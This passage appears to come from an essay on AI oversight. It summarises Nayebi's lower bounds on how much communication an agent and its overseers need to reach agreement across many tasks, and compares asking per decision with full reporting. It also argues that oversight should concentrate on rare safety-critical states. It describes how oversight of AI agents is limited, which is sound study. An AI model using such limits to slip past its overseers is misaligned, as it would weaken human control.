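If asking before every decision is too slow, the overseer and the agent could try to settle many matters in advance. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication such agreement requires. A group of $N$ agents, which can include people, must reach approximate agreement on $M$ tasks. They begin with different prior beliefs. For each task, they exchange messages until they share a prior, and then continue until they agree to within $\varepsilon$, with high probability. Nayebi proves that, for some tasks and priors, the number of bits they must exchange is at least of the order of

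$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Unlimited computing power would not reduce this number. For one agent and one overseer, $N$ is 2. Doubling the number of tasks then doubles the bound, as does reducing the permitted disagreement from 0.1 to 0.01. Adding a second overseer multiplies the bound by 2.25.

Growth in proportion to the number of tasks may be manageable, but the number of states in a task can be a bigger obstacle because it doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact. In a 2025 talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, Nayebi gives upper bounds that rise in proportion to this number. If the agents have limited computing power, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. In one such case, the known procedure could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

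Nayebi concludes in a talk that writing down all of human ethics for an AI won't work, and recommends choosing a small set of values for each setting, or a goal that people can easily agree on, such as keeping humans in control.

Asking about one decision at a time avoids much of this burden, because the overseer only has to say which task matters now. In the earlier example, answering all 1,023 independent yes-or-no questions takes 1,023 bits. Naming the one question the overseer cares about takes about 10 bits, and answering it takes 1. Counting both questions and answers, asking takes fewer bits than a full report as long as the overseer needs no more than 93 answers. An overseer who eventually asks every question exchanges about eleven times as many bits as the full report contains.

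Nayebi's lower bound is for the worst case. Related tasks can require much less communication, as with summaries written before the reader's task is known. If an overseer judges a thousand dams by cost alone, the agent can learn from a single answer what to report about all of them.

The overseer's questions may also miss rare but serious dangers. Nayebi (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* that when there are many states and few samples, training and testing will cover too few of the rare, high-loss states. Oversight should therefore concentrate on safety-critical cases rather than try to cover everything evenly. An agent reporting on a dam should likewise mention a serious risk of collapse even if the overseer asked only about cost. The agent must assume that the overseer would want to know, but it can be almost certain of that without asking.
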